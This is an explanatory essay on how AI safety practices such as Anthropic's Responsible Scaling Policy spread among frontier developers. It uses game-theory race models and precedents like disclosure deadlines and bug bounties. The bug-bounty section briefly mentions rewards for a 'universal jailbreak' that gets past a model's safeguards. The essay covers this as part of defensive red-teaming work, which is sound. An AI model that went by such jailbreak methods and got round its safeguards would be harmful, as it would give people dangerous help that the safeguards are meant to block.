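# The race to the top: how safety practices spread among frontier AI developers

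## What a race to the top in AI safety means

In AI safety, a race to the top is competition in which companies gain by matching or exceeding their rivals' safety, whereas in a race to the bottom they gain by cutting safety below their rivals' level. "Race to the top" also refers to a theory of how an industry might change, in which a safety-minded developer adopts a practice, its rivals copy it, and the practice becomes a norm or a law.

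The standard example is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that Anthropic published in September 2023. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. Version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covered Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, which could give some information about weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that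 a model directly causes.

For level 3, Anthropic listed the security it must have before training such a model and the safeguards it must have before anyone uses it. It would test for warning signs every three months and each time a model's "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. If the tests found warning signs and the security was not ready, Anthropic promised to pause training.

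A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Its safety practices are whatever it does or publishes to reduce the risk from those models, such as tests, safeguards, reports and delays. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. An if-then commitment is a promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches that threshold.

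In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared the rough early if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, the basic first version that a software company releases to learn what is wrong with it. He suggested that critics look less at how rigorous a framework is and more at how often its developer revises it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

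### Where the phrase comes from

Both "race to the top" and "race to the bottom" are older than the AI industry. Economists and lawyers use them to describe states that compete for business by tightening or loosening their rules.

Anthropic's founders expressed part of the idea before they used the phrase "race to the top". In an early interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Daniela Amodei explained why the company had given away tools and about fifteen hours of video lectures on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. She hoped that other organisations would adopt the work and expand on it. Her explanation did not involve competition. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), which does not use the phrase either, Anthropic described competition as a danger, warning that rapid progress might set off races in which corporations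 or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. It also announced that it would soon make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if the company could meet safety standards.

The phrase does appear in the post that announced the RSP six months later. Anthropic hoped that if frontier developers adopted the system as a standard, the result might be a race to the top "where competitive incentives are directly channeled into solving safety problems". A company under such a policy cannot train its next model until it has the safeguards that model requires, so its wish to get ahead becomes a reason to work on safeguards. But this holds across an industry only if rivals have adopted such a policy too, because a company without one can train its next model without those safeguards.

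That autumn, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) used the phrase more loosely, to mean a race in which companies and countries build on each other's frameworks. This is closer to ordinary imitation, and it is the sense still in use.

### Anthropic's theory of change

The fullest account of how the RSP was supposed to work came only in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of the policy. The company described four ways the policy was meant to have an effect and graded itself on each.

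The first route ran inside the company. If launching or training a model depended on having certain safeguards, a large and growing staff would treat those safeguards as urgent. Amodei had told the summit that he spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months, and that employees knew a missed safety deadline could hold up training and products. Anthropic counts this route a success, pointing mainly to a set of classifiers, programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. It built them to block help with chemical and biological weapons and switched them on in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise such policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its RSP, believes the company would not have reached the same resistance to misuse without something very like the RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) adds that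 he is unsure the result was worth all the effort it took. Both judgements come from insiders, though people outside the company can test the safeguard by trying to break it.

The second route was imitation by rivals, which Anthropic called a "race to the top". It hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies, and that these would grow into voluntary industry standards or inform laws. Anthropic reports success here too, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable frameworks within a year, and that California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require published frameworks of some kind. It is harder to say how much of this Anthropic caused, because rivals had more than one reason to write a framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023, had originated the idea and was already consulting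 with several parties about it. The British government was also promoting it, under the name that Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* takes for its title.

The third route was agreement about risk. Anthropic expected it to be clear when a model crossed a capability threshold. It would then put its own safeguards in place, take the evidence to other companies and governments, and urge them to act. By its own account, this mostly failed because the thresholds turned out to be blurred. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies did not settle the matter either, partly because more powerful models were out by the time a study finished.

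The last route was coordination with governments, for safeguards that no single company could put in place alone. Anthropic's example is protecting a model from the most capable state-backed thieves. The research institute RAND judges that level of security currently impossible and thinks it will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that the world would see the danger by the time such measures became necessary. It now says that government action has been slow and that American policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

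### What the designers did not aim for

Karnofsky's list of the original goals is shorter and overlaps with Anthropic's. He wanted policies that would force developers to work urgently on safeguards, a way to test practices that could later inform regulation, and more common knowledge about which risks were real and what would reduce them. He argues that none of these requires an ironclad promise, because companies work to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they have publicly tied to safety.

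He also says that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development, without regulation behind it, was "not a core goal". He allows that a few developers far ahead of everyone else might have slowed development somewhat, but says this was never a major part of the hope.

That is in tension with what was written in 2023. Anthropic committed in bold type to pausing when its safeguards fell behind, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also lists readiness to pause as a component of a good policy. Karnofsky is also speaking from memory, and he led the rewrite that dropped the unilateral promise. But the early documents do support him on the narrower point. They describe one company stopping at one threshold until its safeguards catch up, and METR already allowed that a cautious developer might in some circumstances continue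 if others would not stop. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the stronger impression many readers took away. Amodei told TIME in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog* (2024) that clear proof of danger might get the world to stop for a little while, but that such moments are rare.

### From one company to a law

Put in order, the theory has four steps, and each depends on different people.

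The first developer to adopt a safety practice acts alone and has to work out the details. It can also make the practice easier for others to copy. In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic asked that risk governance be "exportable". Rivals then imitate the first adopter. METR hoped in 2023 that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within months, and that outsiders would compare the policies and press for better ones. Karnofsky argues that the same pressure will apply to risk reports, because one company's good report will make a rival's thin one look bad, though he concedes that the strength of the pressure depends on how worried people are about AI.

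Once enough developers imitate a practice, it becomes a norm, and a developer without it is expected to explain why. The last step is law. METR expected regulators to draw on tested practices and on the people who had run them, and to require more than companies had required of themselves. Karnofsky was later less hopeful, observing that lawmakers find it much easier to require what developers already do than what no developer does, so laws tend to follow existing norms. In his view, no jurisdiction has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

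The race to the top is a collective way through the dangerous period of AI development, because many companies and governments each change their conduct and none has to determine the outcome alone. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, drew the underlying distinction in 2022 between a "pivotal act" by a single actor and a "pivotal process" made up of many acts by many people and institutions.

### The adoption problem

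Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*), made the most direct objection to relying on this process in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, published in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in April 2025. He grants that competition corrects some faults, because customers dislike a model they cannot trust, and once one company has a remedy, the others have to find one. But he argues that pressure to be safer does not guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. Every relevant developer has to adopt practices that are safe enough, and competition does not ensure that they will, which he calls the adoption problem. His example is Meta, which took 17 months to follow Anthropic with its own framework. He wants legal minimum standards as well as competition.

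The objection is strongest where a single failure is enough to cause the harm. Suppose ten developers have models that could help someone build a biological weapon, and nine of them guard those models well. A person who wants the help will go to the tenth. That developer is a holdout, meaning that it can cause the risk but lacks the practice that would reduce it. For other harms, such as everyday unreliability, nine careful developers out of ten still leave most users better off.

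Adler notes that Anthropic has not, to his knowledge, claimed that a race to the top is sufficient. METR wrote in 2023 that voluntary commitments would be insufficient, and Amodei called RSPs a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Their main disagreement with Adler is over how much partial success is worth. Karnofsky says that he aims to reduce risk at the margin, and he rejects the view that the world must either do dramatically better on safety or face near-certain disaster. If he is right, each additional developer with decent safeguards reduces risk somewhat. But a race that improves every developer except the least careful one may reduce risk very little if that developer is the main source of danger.

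### Breadth, depth and durability

To say that a practice has "spread" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to measure them separately.

Breadth is how many developers adopt a practice. That number is of little use unless the reader also knows which developers have not adopted it. Five adopters out of six is a poor result if the sixth can still cause the catastrophe the practice is meant to prevent.

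Depth is how demanding each company's version of a practice is. Many companies promise red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model before its release. In the 2023 announcement of its RSP, Anthropic promised not to release a level 3 model if red-teaming experts found any meaningful potential for catastrophic misuse. Two companies could therefore both report that they do red-teaming when only one had promised to withhold a model based on the results.

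Durability is whether developers keep the practice when it becomes burdensome. It takes the longest of the three to observe, because a promise about a future model demands little of a developer until that model exists. In 2023, when Anthropic made its pledge to pause unilaterally, it placed Claude 2 at level 2 but saw a real risk that the next generation of models would reach level 3. Anthropic had removed the pledge from its policy by the time its models were approaching the thresholds above level 3.

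## When copying a safer rival pays

A developer that sees a rival adopt a safety practice has to decide whether to copy it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of that decision. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better without the practice whatever its rival does, although both firms would be better off if they both had it than if neither did. In an assurance game, a firm does better by making the same choice as its rival.

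The payoffs below are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A does not adopt** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

| Assurance game | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A does not adopt** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The tables are identical except that the 3s and 4s are swapped. Suppose B has already adopted the safety practice. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 3 by copying B and 4 by not copying, so it doesn't copy. B is left with 1, so it drops the practice, and both firms end up with 2. In the assurance game, A gets 4 by copying and 3 by not copying, so it copies, and neither firm then gains by dropping the practice. If the firms play only once, imitation is therefore stable only in the assurance game.

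Two firms in an assurance game can still get stuck with neither adopting the practice, because a firm that adopts alone sees its payoff fall from 2 to 1. In the simplest race to the top, A can adopt visibly before B decides, so B copies and A ends up with 4. If they decide at the same moment, each must guess what the other will do. Let p be the chance that the rival adopts. Adopting is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and holding out is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so adopting is better on average when p is above one half.

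### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes safety as a collective action problem in which many companies would prefer to take less risk, but competition pushes each to go faster. It lists five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a feature of the tables. High trust is a high p. Shared upside is a large payoff when both firms adopt. Low exposure means a firm loses little if it adopts and its rival does not. Low advantage means a lone holdout gains little. Shared downside is a bad result for everyone if nobody adopts.

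In the assurance game, raising the lone adopter's payoff from 1 to 1.5 means a firm should adopt if the chance that its rival will reciprocate is at least one third, rather than one half. Lowering the payoff when neither firm adopts from 2 to 1.5 has the same effect. Neither change makes copying the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where a firm whose rival has adopted still gets 4 by holding out and 3 by copying. If the payoff when neither adopts falls below 1 in that game, each firm would rather adopt alone than have nobody adopt, and the likely result is one adopter and one free rider. Copying lasts only if joint adoption is worth more to a firm than being the lone holdout, so shared upside and low advantage are the most important factors.

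Whether that condition holds depends partly on the market. Askell and colleagues argue that the usual incentives for companies to make safe products, which come from customers, liability law and regulation, all appear weaker in AI than in other industries. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product.

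Their pessimism depends on an assumption, which they acknowledge, that being first to build a system gives a company at least a moderate advantage. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that this often outweighs the benefit of being first. If the same is true of AI, the lone holdout's payoff of 4 shrinks and copying the safer rival becomes more attractive.

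### Models in which one team wins

The best-known formal model of an AI race doesn't allow for copying a safer rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding a disaster. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

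Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and each thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster. The weaker team can score 0.5 by dropping all its precautions. To stay ahead, the stronger team can choose a safety level of only about 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If its lead were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance would be 90 percent.

According to *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, so can information about one another. For example, a leader that knows exactly how far ahead it is also knows how much safety it has to give up to win. In the paper's model, every precaution slows a team down and none helps it sell anything. Teams also choose only once, so none can reward a rival's restraint later.

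The Anh Han, a computer scientist, and co-authors have studied races that last several rounds. In their baseline model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), building a system takes a set number of development steps, which determines whether the race is short or long. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and move faster, but risk a disaster that would harm only themselves.

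*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory to model developers who can either act independently or make a binding agreement to act safely. In the model, developers imitate strategies that earn more than the alternatives. Voluntary commitments led to good outcomes for society in every short-race scenario the paper considered, provided that peers or an institution punished developers that broke their agreements.

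In the prisoner's dilemma table, a penalty of 2 for breaking a pledge would lower the lone holdout's payoff from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it would get by keeping its word, so copying would become stable. The result is therefore narrower than the title might suggest, because it supports pledges with penalties but gives little support to pledges that a firm can abandon without one. A firm that never signs also avoids the penalty, unless its rivals restrain themselves only if it signs.

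People seem to copy unsafe behaviour as readily as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Domingos and Han had participants choose between safe and unsafe development over a series of rounds. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends the game to more than two companies, describes the rules. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. The unsafe move earns more in any single round, but when the race ends, a company's past unsafe moves determine its risk of losing everything it has earned.

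Participants' choices depended on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe move more often. This suggests that companies trailing in a race may be the hardest to persuade to adopt safer practices, even when everyone has the same information. However, players in the laboratory game had no boards, customers or safety staff, and a disaster hit only the company that took the risk.

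### Models in which firms can slow down

Recent models differ on whether fear of a shared disaster could lead firms to slow development, the most expensive safety practice.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if the winner's advantage is big enough, firms race however large the disaster would be. This could happen because, if a disaster is equally likely whichever firm wins, each firm expects the same loss from it whether it races or holds back. Its choice then depends only on the advantage of finishing first.

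In *Racing to Ruin*, published in July 2026, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, find more room for restraint. In their model, each of two firms keeps developing its technology until it decides to stop for good. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm continues whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, as in the assurance game. The same two firms could therefore move from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game as their technology becomes more dangerous.

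Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled firms that can slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in safety research, rises at a fixed rate g, on a scale where a firm's top development speed is 1. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

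The result depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarises how dangerous racing is. It has two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and no lasting restraint is possible from a level start at the threshold.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable, and a strategy of always racing is not.

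With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, where either outcome is possible. A leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races. Racing earns only about 1.5 percent more, but a firm that cares only about profit will still choose it. The economists note that a firm that put some weight on harm to the public would find restraint easier.

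Faster safety research also helps because it reduces the extra growth a firm gets from racing instead of keeping pace with safety. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain restraint.

Transparency supports restraint here, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it encourages firms to cut corners. If firms can see a rival's new model only when it is deployed, a firm can race in secret and build up a lead before anyone responds. When the hazard is moderate, restraint survives only if the delay before rivals see the model is short enough. The results differ mostly because *Racing to the Precipice* models a race with a single choice, in which knowing that a rival is close behind is a reason to cut corners. In a continuing race, a firm that sees a rival break its word can retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation discourages the rival from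 breaking it. The continuing race is closer to how AI companies compete, since they release new models every few months. Even then, evidence that a rival is being careful can support cooperation, but evidence that it is catching up may not.

### Adoption one firm at a time

With more than two firms, whether a safety practice spreads can depend on which firm is willing to adopt it next. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, describes crowds in which each person joins a riot once enough others have joined. Two crowds with almost identical members can behave very differently, because the riot can stop growing if one person in the sequence is missing.

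The same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose each firm that adopts a practice makes it worth 2 more to every other firm, perhaps because customers start to expect it. A firm then adopts the practice if 2k is at least c, where k is the number of other firms that have adopted it and c is the firm's net private cost, meaning what it spends on the practice minus what it gains from it regardless of what other firms do.

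Suppose five firms, A to E, have costs of −1, 1, 3, 5 and 12. A adopts first, because the practice benefits it even if nobody follows. B then sees one adopter and adopts, because 2 is more than its cost of 1. C sees two adopters and adopts because 4 is more than 3, and D sees three and adopts because 6 is more than 5. E sees four adopters, but 8 is less than 12, so it doesn't adopt, and adoption stops at four of the five firms. E would need to see six other adopters, and there are only four other firms. Imitation alone therefore can't lead E to adopt, but adding a penalty of 4 for going without the practice would.

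If B's cost rises from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, only A adopts. B declines because its benefit would be 2, less than its cost, and C and D never see enough adopters to join. An observer could easily conclude that the industry had no interest in the practice, even though four of the five firms would keep it if they all had it. If B and C agreed to adopt together, each would see two other firms adopting, and D would then follow. This supports joint pledges, at least in industries where adoption has stalled for this reason.

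Adoption can collapse just as abruptly. Suppose that in the original case, with A, B, C and D as adopters, every firm's cost rises by 3, as might happen when a promise about future models comes due. D now faces a cost of 8 against a benefit of 6, so it leaves. That leaves C with two fellow adopters and a cost of 6 against a benefit of 4, so it leaves too. B then leaves because its cost is 4 and its benefit is 2. A, now the only adopter, has a cost of 2 and no benefit from others, so it gives up the practice it first adopted alone. All four would have stayed if costs had risen by only 1, but any larger rise makes them all leave.

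### The price of a holdout

How much it matters that E stays out depends on the risk. Suppose that each of the five firms has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a serious accident without the practice and a 0.2 percent chance with it, and that accidents at different firms are independent. The chance of at least one accident in a given year is 1 minus the chance that every firm avoids one.

| Firms with the practice | Chance of an accident in one year | Chance over ten years |
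|---|---|---|
| None of five | 9.6% | 64% |
| Four of five | 2.8% | 25% |
| All five | 1.0% | 10% |

These figures give some support to both sides of the dispute between Adler and Karnofsky over partial success. Four adopters remove most of the risk, which favours Karnofsky's aim of reducing risk at the margin. But the industry still faces almost three times the risk it would if the holdout joined, and most of that risk comes from the holdout, which favours Adler.

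The assumption that the firms' risks are independent fits accidents better than deliberate misuse. If people whom the four careful firms turn away go to the holdout, the holdout's risk rises. If it reached 8 percent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 8.7 percent, not much lower than if no firm had adopted the practice.

### Whether the industry is a prisoner's dilemma

Karnofsky does not think the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He declines to name them and acknowledges that this could change.

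Karnofsky describes a reason to reject the assurance game, in which a firm does better by joining a rival's pause than by exploiting it. This does not quite work as a reason to reject the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a firm that keeps going while its rival pauses gets 4, its best possible result, so every firm would welcome a rival's pause.

For the race not to be a prisoner's dilemma either, a firm would have to prefer everyone racing to everyone pausing. Game theorists call this deadlock, and it amounts to swapping the 2s and 3s in the prisoner's dilemma table. A company might have such preferences because it thinks the danger is small, or because it expects to win. Karnofsky may well have deadlock in mind, since he also says he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma would all gain from an enforceable agreement and might even ask for one, whereas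 a firm with deadlock preferences would lobby against it.

Public statements are some evidence against deadlock, at least among the leading companies. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind if he would back a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. By September, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all voiced support for Amodei's proposal to pace AI development.

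A firm gives up little by making these statements, and in a prisoner's dilemma it benefits from persuading its rivals that it would reciprocate. These also may not be the companies Karnofsky meant. One firm determined to race may be enough to spoil the arrangement. *Racing to Ruin* includes a version in which each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms would have been willing to stop.

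Karnofsky's conclusion that a company should not bind itself to pause alone does not depend on which label is right, because in a single round of either game, a firm that pauses alone loses and its rival does not follow. The stronger objection is that a commitment can change the game. One reader replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a commitment works by convincing others in advance that its maker will keep it even if doing so becomes a bad idea, and compared this to nuclear deterrence. Such a commitment could help if rivals have assurance-game payoffs and doubt one another, but it would not sway a rival that wants to race regardless of what others do.

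It is also hard to make a promise depend on rivals' conduct, as the competitor clauses in some safety frameworks do. Karnofsky says that Anthropic often cannot tell how good its competitors' safeguards are or how capable their internal models are. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same delay in information makes restraint harder to sustain.

Companies may still copy safety practices that demand less of them, and Karnofsky expects some of this. He used to think companies would compete on the text of their policies, which would then improve their behaviour. He now expects some companies to do good work because they have employees who believe in it, and others to then feel pressure to match whatever parts of that work outsiders can see. A company can publish a better risk report without falling behind in the race, so the same two firms may be in an assurance game over reports and a prisoner's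 dilemma over pauses.

### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured the payoffs. The models derive outcomes from assumed costs and benefits, so they can't establish whether a particular practice costs a particular company 1 or 12. Most of them also treat a practice as something a firm either has or lacks, or as a single quantity it can raise or lower. Real frameworks have many parts, and a company can copy the visible ones and skip the expensive ones. In the threshold example, such a company would count as an adopter and encourage others to join, while its accident risk stayed close to 2 percent.

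The models also usually assume that a company acts as a single agent seeking profit. Askell and colleagues do not find this assumption plausible, but use it as a worst case because most of a company's other motives, including its employees' concern about harm, push towards more safety. They warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit could be self-fulfilling.

For the race to the top, the models' most important omission may be the effect of competition on safety research. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more safety always means less speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, that no firm can change. Anthropic's original argument for its RSP was that competition would speed up safety research. If that is right, g would rise as more firms adopted such policies, and restraint would become easier to sustain. Neither model can test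 this idea, because both fix the relationship between competition and safety before the race begins.

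## How voluntary security and disclosure practices spread through the technology industry

Software companies copied one another's security practices long before AI developers wrote safety frameworks. Five of those practices give some idea of how far imitation can spread a practice and what else is required: deadlines for fixing software flaws, payments to people who report flaws, reports on government demands for user data, encrypted web traffic, and a security pledge that the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched in 2024.

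### Deadlines for fixing flaws

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the company that makes the software (the vendor) and stays quiet until there is a fix. In the older form of this practice, the vendor decided how long the researcher stayed quiet. Google's researchers worked this way for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, according to Google Project Zero (2019), and vendors never fixed some flaws.

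In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, whether or not the vendor agreed to the deadline. If there was no fix by then, the team published the technical details, where both customers and attackers could read them.

Other researchers already set disclosure deadlines. When Google (2015) extended the 90-day rule to the rest of the company, it cited Yahoo's 90-day policy and the 120-day policy of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers. Project Zero made the 90-day deadline famous, and others modelled their policies on it, including Facebook in September 2020, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. Nobody seems to have counted what share of researchers use a deadline.

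By July 2025, vendors had met Project Zero's deadline for 95.5 percent of 2,131 flaws, and the team had published the other 95 before users had a patch. In February 2015, the team began allowing 14 extra days to vendors that were about to release a fix, a change that Willis (2020) credits to discussions with vendors. Over the next decade, vendors fixed 85 percent of flaws within 90 days and another 12 percent within the extra 14 days.

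Compliance varied by company. Schoen (2022) found that between 2019 and 2021, Google fixed 95 percent of the flaws in its own products within 90 days and Microsoft fixed 76 percent, while Oracle missed even the extended deadline for four of its seven flaws. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. It would still have fallen to about 53 days if each group of vendors had kept its 2019 share of the reports, so the drop was not just a result of the team reporting more flaws to faster companies. But roughly two-thirds of this adjusted drop comes from a mixed group of vendors with few reports each, and Schoen warns that the team may have studied different products in that group.

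He also suspects that vendors treat Project Zero's reports as a special case because they know the team will publish. The team acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline. The figures are therefore better evidence that a deadline speeds up the fix it applies to than that the whole industry became faster at fixing bugs.

A vendor can also meet the deadline without protecting anyone. When a chip maker fixes a flaw, the phone maker still has to build the fix into an update, and the owner has to install it. Willis (2025) announced a trial to shorten that delay. About a week after Project Zero reports a flaw, it says publicly that it has made the report.

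In November 2026, Google Project Zero adopted a much stricter policy, described in Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team now discloses bugs after 90 days whether or not there is a fix. The policy removes the grace period and the extra month that vendors had received since 2021 for users to install a patch. The deadline drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

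Project Zero's reason is that language models help attackers find the same flaws and turn a patch into an attack almost at once. The team itself also finds more flaws, up from a few a year in some products to several a week, which leaves no time to negotiate over each one. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* gives the example of security researcher Himanshu Anand, who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it before him, all within six weeks.

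Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* points out that this puts Anthropic a year ahead of Project Zero. The timing is weak evidence of a race to the top, because both organisations were responding to the same change in attackers' abilities, and three days is very little time to copy a policy.

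A shorter deadline burdens vendors much more than the researchers who set it. This may be why the standard has become stricter just as meeting it has become harder. Researchers can therefore ask for too much. Vendors told Project Zero that moving immediately to 30 days might lead some of them to stop trying, and the staged schedule is partly a response. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

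### Paying people who find flaws

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a flaw. Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered one in 1995, and few companies followed for the next fifteen years. Google began paying for reports of flaws in its browser and websites in 2010. Facebook followed in 2011, Microsoft in 2013 and Apple in 2016, though Apple's program was at first by invitation only.

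Bounties are cheap for a large company because it pays only for results. They also give researchers an alternative to selling a flaw to someone who may want to exploit it. Firms such as HackerOne made bounties easier to offer by running programmes for other companies. Even so, it was mostly technology companies that offered them. HackerOne reported in 2017 that 94 percent of the 2,000 large public companies on a Forbes list had no published policy for receiving reports of flaws, let alone paying for them. HackerOne had a commercial reason to emphasise this gap, but it is easy to check whether a company has published a policy.

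A bounty is also weak evidence that a company is open to scrutiny, because the company can choose who takes part, what they may test and whether they may publish. For example, Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards across many topics. The programme was open only to people the company invited, at least initially.

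In *Expanding Transparency*, Google announced that it would automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed. It hopes that other companies will do the same. The company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, because researchers use AI to find flaws and write them up. These duplicates reveal nothing new but take staff time to read, so bounty programmes now take somewhat more work to run.

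### Reports on government data requests

In 2010, Google began publishing the number of government demands for its users' data, broken down by country. Twitter followed in 2012 and Microsoft in March 2013.

Three months later, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents that named several large technology companies as sources of data for the agency. Facebook, Yahoo and Apple published their first reports before the end of the year, and the telephone companies Verizon and AT&T followed in early 2014. Amazon was the last of the five largest American technology companies to publish one, in June 2015.

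The leak gave the companies a strong commercial reason to publish reports on government demands for data. Customers, especially abroad, suspected that the government had free access to their data, and companies could counter that suspicion by publishing a count of the formal demands they received. The reports also cost little to produce, since a company's lawyers already had to handle each demand. No complete list exists of companies that receive such demands, so the share that publish a report is unknown.

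US law limited what the reports could reveal. Under a January 2014 settlement with the Justice Department, companies could publish the number of national security demands they received only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 249 or 0 to 999, so a reader can't tell whether a company in the lowest range received 200 demands or none. Congress put a similar system into law the next year.

The practice has also proved easy to drop. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company, now X, did not publish another full report until September 2024. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act now requires all but the smallest online services to publish the number of orders they receive from national authorities. Elsewhere, publication is still mostly voluntary.

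### Encrypted web traffic

HTTPS encrypts what passes between a browser and a website, so someone on the same network can't read or alter it. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, mainly for payments. For the next twenty years, most other pages didn't use it. A site needed a certificate to prove its identity, and the owner usually had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it.

A few large companies acted first, out of embarrassment. In October 2010 a programmer released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone on a shared wireless network take over other people's Facebook and Twitter sessions. Facebook offered HTTPS as an option three months later and made it the default in 2013. Millions of smaller sites had not been embarrassed in this way, so they did not have the same reason to act.

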